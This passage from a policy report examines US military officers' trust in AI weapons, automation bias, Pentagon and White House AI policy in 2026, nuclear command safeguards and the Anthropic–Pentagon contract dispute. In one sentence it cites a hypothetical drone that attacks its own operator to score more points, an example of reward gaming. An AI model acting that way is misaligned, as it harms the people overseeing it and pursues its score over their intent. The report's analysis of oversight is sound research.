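The scores also help show whether distrust of full autonomy means "never" or "not yet". On average, the best precision added 0.11 to trust and full autonomy took away 0.09, so better performance could make up for the loss of human control, as a "not yet" view would predict. For strikes, however, full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12, slightly more than the best precision could restore. One officer expressed the "never" view, writing, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is".

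Some early conclusions from this survey need qualifying. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier article on the same answers, emphasised compliance with international law. In the full analysis, regulation raised trust, but whether the rules were American or international made no significant difference. The 2026 article is not a replication, so it cannot independently confirm the earlier findings.

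In November 2023, Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

Other studies give some reason to doubt that younger officers will be less critical. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) found that cadets who trusted AI in theory were still conservative about its proper use and oversight, according to Kahn and colleagues. At West Point in 2025, cadets who rejected the statement that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who accepted it by 7 percentage points. Among the public, those who accepted it were ahead by 27 points.

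In an Australian survey, Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt asked 800 trainee officers whether they would deploy on a combat mission in a team with robots. When the robots had the most freedom to act on their own, most trainees said they were "unwilling" or "somewhat unwilling", according to The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with*. The survey aimed to find which perceived risks and benefits most affected that willingness, according to *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It also asked about design features, such as a way to see how confident a robot was in its decisions. Trainees' attitudes may have changed since the survey, which dates from 2020 or earlier, before LLMs came into wide use.

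### Supporting a system without trusting it

An officer can support adopting a system without trusting it to perform as expected. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, measured support and trust separately in another experiment at the two war colleges. He randomly assigned officers to one of four scenarios or to a baseline. The scenarios differed in whether AI made battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine oversaw them, and the baseline omitted these details.

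Officers were most wary of AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust in it was 18.8 per cent lower than the baseline, and their support was 18.3 per cent lower. When a human oversaw the strategic decisions, trust was only 10.5 per cent lower. But officers supported AI significantly more than they trusted it when it made battlefield decisions under machine oversight.

Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept the kind of warfare that Army and Navy planners expect. They may also have less worrying reasons. An officer who doubts a weapon might still want the Army to buy a few to test, or expect engineers to fix the faults before a war.

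Competition may explain part of the gap. In this survey, officers who believed the United States had to adopt AI because other countries were doing so tended to trust the technology more. But in the experiment with nine scenarios, trust did not change when officers read that China or Russia had adopted the same technology. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because officers were randomly assigned the country they read about. Its result suggests that a rival's progress may be a reason to buy a weapon but does not persuade officers that the weapon works.

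People may also support a technology that they would not want to use themselves. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of representative samples of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and 2020, which found them less willing to accept AI in their own lives. People who were more familiar with AI were more supportive of self-driving cars, robotic surgery and automated cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. The Australian trainees may have been reluctant partly because they had to imagine themselves beside the robot, while the war-college officers were judging a policy.

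### What a human in the loop can catch

Human approval prevents a wrong attack only if the person notices the software's mistake. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, published by Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes automation bias as the chief danger when humans and machines work together. In the West Point results, however, the cadets usually resisted bad advice.

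The test made it fairly easy to reject bad advice. Cadets gave their own answer before they heard the advice, and in the easier rounds they could check it against the picture. The advice was also wrong so often that they had good reason to doubt it. A targeting officer may see the software's recommendation first, have no independent picture to check it against, and have seen the software be right all week. Such an officer would therefore probably make more errors than the cadets, whose error rate was 8 per cent.

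More accurate software can make people less careful. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 80 of those, leaving 20. Engineers then improve the software until only 20 targets are wrong, but the reviewer comes to rely on it and catches only two. The number of wrong targets attacked falls only from 20 to 18, although the software makes a fifth as many mistakes.

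The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Some of the staff who expected Maven to flag outdated records before the Minab strike may have made this error.

Distrusting good advice causes a different kind of harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, whose crew misidentified an airliner despite correct data from the ship's combat system. The harm depends on the advice. An army usually loses a target it may find again when a reviewer rejects a sound proposal to attack, but children may die if the reviewer ignores a sound warning that a building is a school. Commanders could therefore let a reviewer reject a target without giving a reason, but require a second person's agreement to override a warning.

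### Training and conduct under fire

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the West Point cadets more resistant to wrong advice. The academy teaches all cadets about AI, and it devoted the 2024–25 academic year to the theme of humans and machines on the battlefield. But nobody randomly assigned cadets to receive the training or not, so selection, motivation or other military training could explain their results. In the researchers' analysis, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice.

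A small civilian experiment gives more direct evidence. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with advice from software. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, though not always thoroughly enough. Armed forces could easily do the same by planting mistakes in the software's advice during exercises.

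Training can also increase deference. After American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003, a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system's software. Orders can increase deference too. If a headquarters tells staff to accept the software's recommendations, teaching them about automation bias won't do much to change their behavior, because they are following orders.

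Questionnaires are a poor guide to how people will act on a machine's advice. At West Point, people's stated trust in AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice, although both measurements came from the same short session. Lushenko's finding that officers trust autonomous weapons less therefore doesn't show that they would check such weapons more carefully. He also notes that his survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

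Defense One (2026) reported that the West Point researchers wanted to test whether the pressures of battle would make troops more likely to trust faulty advice. A 7-second limit put the cadets under some time pressure, but they were not in danger and had no commander demanding a decision. Fear and fatigue could make people defer to a machine because checking takes effort, or ignore it because they have already decided what they are seeing. A better test would put a tired headquarters staff through a long exercise, plant false targets and valid warnings in the software's output, and record which ones the staff caught.

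## Which warnings have American civilian leaders accepted, and which have they rejected?

Civilian leaders decide which tests the armed forces run and whether a weapon has to wait for the results. Between 2017 and 2024, they wrote several of the officers' warnings into policy. Since 2025, they have kept the main restrictions, as far as outsiders can tell, but changed much of the surrounding process to speed up approvals.

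A policy can match an officer's warning without having been caused by it. Drafts, minutes or memoirs could show that officials changed a policy because an officer objected, but hardly any are public. When the warnings and policies were issued, and the reasons officials gave, are weaker evidence, and for most of these policies they suggest other causes.

### Cautions that became policy

General Selva wanted the Pentagon to keep its restriction on letting robots decide to kill, and it kept the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 for another five and a half years. His testimony probably had little to do with that, because officials had already renewed the directive with minor changes in May 2017, two months before he spoke. The written rule was also looser than the restriction he described.

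The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI came from a civilian panel. In 2018 defence officials asked the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers then chaired by Eric Schmidt, to propose them. The board consulted for about 15 months, and Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted five principles in February 2020. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the first four, people stay answerable for the AI's use, developers take what the Arms Control Association quotes as "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", others can audit how developers built it, and developers test it for a defined purpose.

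The "governable" principle comes closest to addressing Selva's fear of robots that nobody knows how to control. It requires a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The board had proposed the words "unintended escalatory or other behavior", but the Pentagon dropped "escalatory". The adopted text still covers accidental escalation as a form of unintended behaviour, but no longer mentions it explicitly.

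Jack Shanahan, who was still a serving officer, ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was responsible for putting the principles into practice, and he defended them in public. His support doesn't show that officers' advice produced the policy. The Pentagon also had a separate motive, since it wanted to work with engineers like the Google employees who had protested against Project Maven in 2018.

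In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, added six tenets for applying the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One, "warfighter trust", called for training and testing that would let troops judge how far to rely on a system. Another brought the principles into the process for deciding what a new weapon must be able to do. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs chairs the council that approves those requirements, so a senior officer was directly involved in applying the policy. The public record does not show that an officer suggested it.

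The end of Directive 3000.09's ten-year term is enough to explain its 2023 revision. According to Lawfare, that term ended in 2022, and confusion about the old text had spread inside the Pentagon, where some leaders treated senior review as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. Michael Horowitz, the civilian official in charge of the revision, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* that he wanted "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon". Officers on both sides of the argument could find something to like in the new text. It brought in the ethical principles and, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported, created the working group that supports senior reviews. It also made clear to developers that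 they could build autonomous weapons if they followed the procedure.

### Nuclear weapons, the clearest acceptance

In August 2019 two American writers on nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated system for ordering nuclear retaliation. They reasoned that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to respond. Shanahan rejected the idea at a Georgetown University conference the next month. He said that nobody supported bringing AI into the Pentagon more strongly than he did, but that he would pause in one area, nuclear command and control.

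Commanders of the nuclear forces took a similar position. General John Hyten, who led US Strategic Command until 2019, wanted a human in nuclear decisions but saw a supporting role for AI. General Anthony Cotton, who later held the same post, told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. He also asked for research into unexpected behaviour by AI models and how AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly.

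The steps of a launch decision help explain Cotton's worry about indirect entry. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, and officers judge whether it is real. The president then decides, and crews authenticate the order before carrying it out. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the president might have only a few minutes to decide. A human could make the final decision and still start a war by mistake if software wrongly reported an attack, as the Soviet system did to Petrov in 1983.

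Civilian leaders accepted the officers' position, but their statements call for human control over different steps. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The administration repeated that rule in October 2024 in a framework issued with National Security Memorandum 25, its main policy on AI and national security. A month later, after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, the American and Chinese governments affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

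That December, Congress stated in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. This is a statement of policy, and "should" is weaker than a ban. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a stricter proposal in the Senate's draft of the act for fiscal year 2027, which would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

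| Text | What it protects | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Human role in informing the president's decision and carrying it out | Policy of the previous administration |
| Framework issued with Memorandum 25, October 2024 | The same | Apparently rescinded in June 2026 |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment, with no means of checking it |
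| Defence authorisation act, December 2024 | Safeguards, checking of orders, human action in carrying out the decision | Law |
| Senate committee's draft, June 2026 | Decision to launch or detonate | Not enacted |

The two texts that protected the warning stage are the least secure. In June 2026 President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which seems to include the framework. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, but it called for a classified annex within 90 days that could contain a similar rule. The omission is therefore poor evidence that the administration wants machines involved in launch decisions. However, the administration did withdraw an explicit public promise without replacing it in the same document.

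Cotton handed Strategic Command to Admiral Richard Correll in December 2025, and his promise does not bind Correll. The 2024 law remains the firmest public commitment for both the command and the president, but it barely covers software that detects and interprets an attack. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the Senate committee left the ban out of its draft.

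This was probably the easiest warning for civilians to accept. The officers were defending an existing practice, and accepting the warning did not require canceling a weapon. A rule that only a human may order a launch also protects the president's own authority.

### The January strategy and its removal board

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, set a different priority for the rest of military AI in the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told the department to approach such trade-offs as if it were at war. Hegseth doesn't define alignment, but in AI research it usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its designers want. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone, which attacked its operator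 to score more points, would be an example of bad alignment.

His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing, evaluation and certification, along with contracting and hiring. In remarks printed in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, likewise said in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that speed "defines victory in the AI era".

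Hegseth has a point about delay. Troops who wait two years for a tool that would have saved them are as badly off as troops with a faulty one, and officials rarely count the harm from waiting. But he treats delay as the greater risk for all military AI. That may well be true of software that schedules truck repairs. For software that picks people to attack, it depends on the error rate and on how urgently troops need the software, and the memorandum gives no estimate of either.

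To remove the blockers, Hegseth told Michael to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. This could matter greatly for autonomous weapons, because senior review is Pentagon policy, not statute. Under the directive, which Hegseth's memorandum does not mention, only the deputy secretary can waive that review. The board can also escalate problems to higher officials, but the memorandum does not make clear whether it must send senior-review cases to the deputy secretary or can waive the review itself. Sending them to the deputy secretary would keep the existing rule but make waivers quicker to obtain. Letting the board waive the review would make the three signatures required at each stage optional.

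Michael's two jobs also conflict. He sets the minimum reliability thresholds and signs the first senior review, but he is now responsible for removing obstacles to fielding too. A conscientious official could do both, but anyone in that position has little incentive to be slow.

The board cannot waive some legal protections. Federal law requires independent operational tests before a major weapons programme goes into full production, though a cheap drone or a software update may be too small to count as one. The laws of war also apply regardless of what the Pentagon waives.

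### New models within 30 days

The same strategy requires contracts that let the Pentagon deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and officials must treat this as a primary criterion when they buy models. The rule does not by itself put new models into weapons, and Directive 3000.09 would still require new testing if an update substantially changed how an autonomous weapon worked.

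One of the strategy's seven priority projects, Agent Network, aims to develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A new model could therefore reach people who choose targets about a month after its public release.

Whether a month is enough depends on the test. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000, engineers could put 3,000 written questions to a model in an afternoon, although someone would need to know the right answers. A realistic exercise in which staff officers use the model's advice might take a day, so ten teams would complete only about 300 in a month. The written test can measure the model's accuracy, but not whether tired officers notice its mistakes.

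Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models to its most secret networks from one to eight in May 2026. If each released a new model every three months, evaluators would face 32 models a year, or about one every 11 days.

### What the presidential memorandum changed

NSPM-11 gave presidential backing to faster adoption of AI. Its stated reason is that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors developed autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called the memorandum a shift from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first". The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accused it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

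The memorandum affects weapon approvals mainly by ordering a new version of Directive 3000.09, and does not itself approve or exempt any weapon. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the new version could "radically" change the American approach (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The memorandum also removed a layer of rules above the Pentagon's own, the framework issued with Memorandum 25, which had listed prohibited uses of AI and required agencies to assess and test high-impact uses. Trump ordered officials to write a replacement governance policy within 90 days.

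Kane and Chaudhry criticize the White House's NSPM-11 for requiring safe AI without naming an office to ensure it, and for requiring new models within a month. The first and main criticism holds, because no single official is responsible for making sure a given model is safe enough before troops use it. NSPM-11 does require the director of national intelligence and the secretary of defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, or by 3 October. It also calls for an AI test range, but the range depends on money from Congress. The second criticism is unfair, because the 30-day deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy, while NSPM-11 calls for deployment "without delay".

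### Delay as a recorded risk

In a 28 September 2026 memorandum on weapons that bring down drones, Hegseth applied the argument about delay to individual approvals. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon. If officials reject a request, they must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. If they don't answer within 30 days, the requester must alert the secretary's office.

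The memorandum changes several other steps:

- Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need.
- The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials must issue interim or conditional approvals when tests show low or manageable risk.
- One service has to use another's test results where they apply.

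A corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Hegseth's stated reason is that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The correction also changed how completed legal reviews reach the Pentagon's general counsel and removed a line about coordinating a fielding review with one of the counsel's deputies. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes.

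Weighing both risks is sensible, and either can be larger. Suppose a base can use a new interceptor now or test it for another month. If there is a 1 in 50 chance of an attack that month in which the interceptor would save five lives, waiting would lead to 0.1 deaths on average. If the untested interceptor has a 1 in 200 chance of bringing down a light aircraft with four people aboard, using it would lead to 0.02 deaths on average, and the base should use it. Near a busy airfield, where that chance might be 1 in 20, using it would lead to 0.2 deaths on average, and the base should wait.

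The reporting rules require more of an official who refuses a weapon than of one who approves it, though. An official who refuses has to write an explanation, which goes to a task force whose purpose is to field these weapons. Under the reported terms, an official who approves doesn't have to write a similar record of the risk. Over many decisions, officials will probably approve some weapons that they would have held back based on their own estimates.

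This procedure is fairly safe to try on counter-drone weapons. They attack machines, so Selva's objection hardly applies, and many supervised ones are already exempt from senior review. The memorandum also leaves the rules for operating them unchanged. The procedure would be much more dangerous for weapons that target people, but nothing published so far extends it to them.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

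On 30 September, two days after signing the first counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", he said, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He argued that the United States needs many cheap autonomous systems as well as sophisticated weapons. He said the lesson from Ukraine is that an army needs "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", not that a certain drone wins wars (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*).

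Preparations for the Autonomous Warfare Command are called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs trader, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. They plan to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027 and to send the president a nominee to lead it by 7 January, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

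The command would change who asks for autonomous weapons, how they try them out and how strongly they can press for approval. By itself, it won't change which officials approve the weapons in a senior review. Its commander, a four-star officer whose job is to spread autonomous systems, will want them approved, and the vice chairman would have to be willing to refuse.

Hegseth wants to test systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat. West and Strasiser wrote on 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon expands or cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also promised that nobody would declare systems "ready on paper". This partly answers the complaint that trials don't resemble war, since simulated enemies on test ranges are less inventive than real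 ones.

Combat is a poor way to test for the mistakes that worry Admiral Bradley, however. Crews can count destroyed vehicles on video, but finding out whether a burnt-out truck belonged to a farmer takes an investigation, which may be impossible at the front line. If crews record only the enemy vehicles, a drone that destroys 95 of them and a civilian bus will look excellent. The directive also calls for realistic testing before fielding, so combat trials can add to that evidence but can't replace it unless the rule changes.

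The services are already acting on the plan. The day after the speech, the acting Army secretary ordered the Army to create its own command for autonomous systems. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he wants the Army to prioritize fielding several kinds no later than fiscal year 2028, including artillery and rocket systems, combat vehicles and minefield-clearing machines. Many such machines need no authority to choose targets, so the order is better evidence of how fast the Army will buy robots than of what it will let them decide.

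Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare led by Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes autonomous weapons. The study will identify gaps in the Pentagon's capabilities, and its report is due on 28 January 2027. Officers may contribute, but Musk and Luckey run companies that could sell the Pentagon the means to fill those gaps.

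### Has testing kept up?

The critics' best reply is that the Pentagon has expanded its use of AI without a matching increase in the people, facilities and lawyers needed to evaluate it. Kane and Chaudhry, who make this argument, don't object to speed itself and agree that many of the old barriers were "long overdue for removal". A single test before deployment is no longer enough, because generative models do many tasks and change often, whereas older military AI did one task and stayed the same after testing.

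The budget figures support them. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 cut the proposed budget of its independent operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The administration also sought $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The amount of testing needed depends more on the variety of drones than on how many are produced, because a thousand identical drones need little more testing than a hundred. The new policies aim to increase the number of different designs, software versions and settings, all of which require more testing.

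Hegseth's strategy partly addresses the warnings by calling for "continuous field experimentation", in which troops try a tool, report problems within days and get a corrected version. This works well when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, as when a program drafts a bad supply order, but badly when they kill people or stay hidden.

Rushing could even slow adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that troops learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and then work around it. The West Point cadets' caution about untested advisers gives this some support. The Pentagon's priority projects were supposed to give their first demonstrations by July 2026. In August, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' progress, but they don't show that haste caused the delay.

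In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle, Human Rights Watch's deputy crisis director, argued that a "sole focus" on maximum lethality, Hegseth's stated aim, is incompatible with protecting civilians. Hegseth has complained of "stupid rules of engagement", the orders that tell troops when they may fire. NSPM-11 lists minimising harm to civilians among AI's benefits, but the January strategy measures AI projects by speed, use and effect on the mission, and does not call for officials to track wrong targets.

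### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly tried to make the existing rules visible and harder to remove. The fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act, the latest in force, requires the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09. The House and Senate committee versions also called for governance frameworks and teams to assess AI models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The final act kept a cross-functional team for that work.

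The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a covered system, that manual control be available as a fail-safe, and that the system record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures and near misses.

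Putting the review into statute could matter more than any of the new requirements, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory rules. The records would help with Joseph Chapa's worry that nobody can reconstruct how software reached a recommendation, and the Pentagon could use the repository to count errors like the one at Minab.

The requirement for supervision is harder to apply. Autonomy is most useful when jamming cuts a drone's radio link, but the drone then can't receive an order to stop. If the final law required a working link throughout the attack, it could rule out weapons like the Harpy. If the law accepted a preset time limit as a way to stop the drone, it would add little to the current directive.

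The draft that contains these proposals also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the proposals are not an attempt to stop the technology. The committee's Republican majority accepted language based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, but on this subject the two sides disagree more about oversight than about the weapons.

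The committee also wants a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Its version would have its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A command that promotes and tests a weapon would have a reason to pass it, so the independent test office would have to be strong enough to check the command's results.

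Hegseth may not have to wait for Congress. According to the National Law Review, existing law lets the president create a combatant command and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate must confirm its commander and some of the buying powers may need legislation. Vincent reports that Congress must authorise the command by statute, but that West and Strasiser expect Hegseth to delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

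By early December 2026 Congress had not finished the 2027 act. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Republican chairman of the House committee has doubts about legislating for the new command. Disputes over the total defence budget and Iran have also delayed the act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

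Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January. If the act fails before then, the next Congress will have to start again. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) puts Reed in line to chair the Senate committee, where he could revive his own text, but a president who dislikes it could veto the bill.

### Argument, assertion and silence

The administration has answered the warning about reliability with two arguments. Hegseth says delay is the greater risk, and Michael says the permitted level of autonomy should depend on the danger of a mistake. They are also following military advice on speed, since General Caine, the senior officer in uniform, publicly agrees with them about it. Their case would be stronger if they published error rates and explained which ones they consider acceptable.

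Civilian leaders have largely accepted the officers' warnings about deception and hacking. NSPM-11 calls for joint exercises in which experts attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and for standard ways to keep those systems secure. It is also meant to stop companies from changing or disabling AI that troops depend on, a concern that grew out of the dispute with Anthropic.

Civilian leaders have responded much less fully to the problem of holding commanders responsible for unpredictable software. NSPM-11 says commanders "remain responsible and accountable", but that passage is about protecting civil liberties and privacy. The memorandum does not explain how a commander can fairly be held responsible for an attack that nobody could have predicted.

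Civilian leaders have responded most unevenly to warnings about escalation. They accepted the warning about nuclear launches, which already matched existing practice. But neither Hegseth's January strategy nor NSPM-11 discusses how conventional weapons acting at machine speed might start or widen a war.

Officials have mostly sidestepped the moral objection by saying that a human remains in charge. A permanent rule to that effect would meet Selva's concern, but the April targeting doctrine leaves room for fully autonomous systems. NDTV reports that the doctrine concedes that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but the doctrine does not supply them.

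## What did retired officers say in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

During contract negotiations in the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Retired officers and former service secretaries then criticised the Pentagon in court and in a letter to Congress, mostly for how it had treated Anthropic.

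### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

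In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

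Hegseth's January strategy required every Pentagon AI contract to include the "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he met Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable", and said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

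Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. On 3 March he issued a formal determination, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from the department's systems within 180 days. American forces were using Claude against Iran at the time.

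### Michael's case for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's main argument is about who has the right to decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that makes artillery shells does not choose where the Army fires them. If every AI supplier added its own rules, a headquarters using several models would have to check each supplier's rules before acting. Trump made the point more crudely, accusing Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

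Michael added a practical argument on the *All-In* podcast in March, WTOP reported. He had asked Anthropic to imagine that the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. If sensors needed 25 seconds to confirm the detection and an interceptor needed 55 seconds to reach the missile, the operator would have ten seconds to read the screen and approve the shot. That might be enough for one missile but not for five. Michael also doubted that a human could identify the target by eye. He considered an automatic response low-risk because it would happen in space, against something that was already attacking.

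His second example was a laser that shoots down drones while the soldiers on a base are asleep. Directive 3000.09 already permits such a laser, though it would need senior review if nobody on duty supervised it.

Michael himself said Anthropic offered him exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, so the scenarios don't show that its restriction would have left the country undefended. They do illustrate why he didn't want to have to ask for exceptions. He said he wanted a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle", and that "exceptions doesn't work" because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

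This worry about dependence is stronger than the missile scenario. A commander who has planned around software needs to know that it will be available in unforeseen situations. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". A limit that both sides know in advance is easier to plan around than a sudden refusal, but only if they agree on what it covers. A supplier might call a drone with terminal guidance fully autonomous, although US policy does not, and the supplier and the military would then be arguing about definitions during a war.

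Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, he said Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He reasoned that weapons developers make up much of the Pentagon's supply chain, so a company that won't serve them is a risk to it. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on the partisan blog Freedom Bunker, quotes the interview at length. The court record describes only the two narrower restrictions by the end of the talks. Michael may have been thinking of Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter.

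### The brief from 22 former leaders

Anthropic sued in March, and 22 former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed an amicus brief, which lets people outside a case inform the court. The retired officers include Michael Hayden, an Air Force general who later ran the CIA, and Thad Allen, a Coast Guard admiral who led the government's response to Hurricane Katrina (Newsday, 2026). The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* also lists former secretaries of the Navy (Richard Danzig and Carlos Del Toro), the Air Force (Frank Kendall and F. Whitten Peters) and the Army (Christine Wormuth). Service secretaries are civilian appointees, so the brief reflects both civilian and military opinion.

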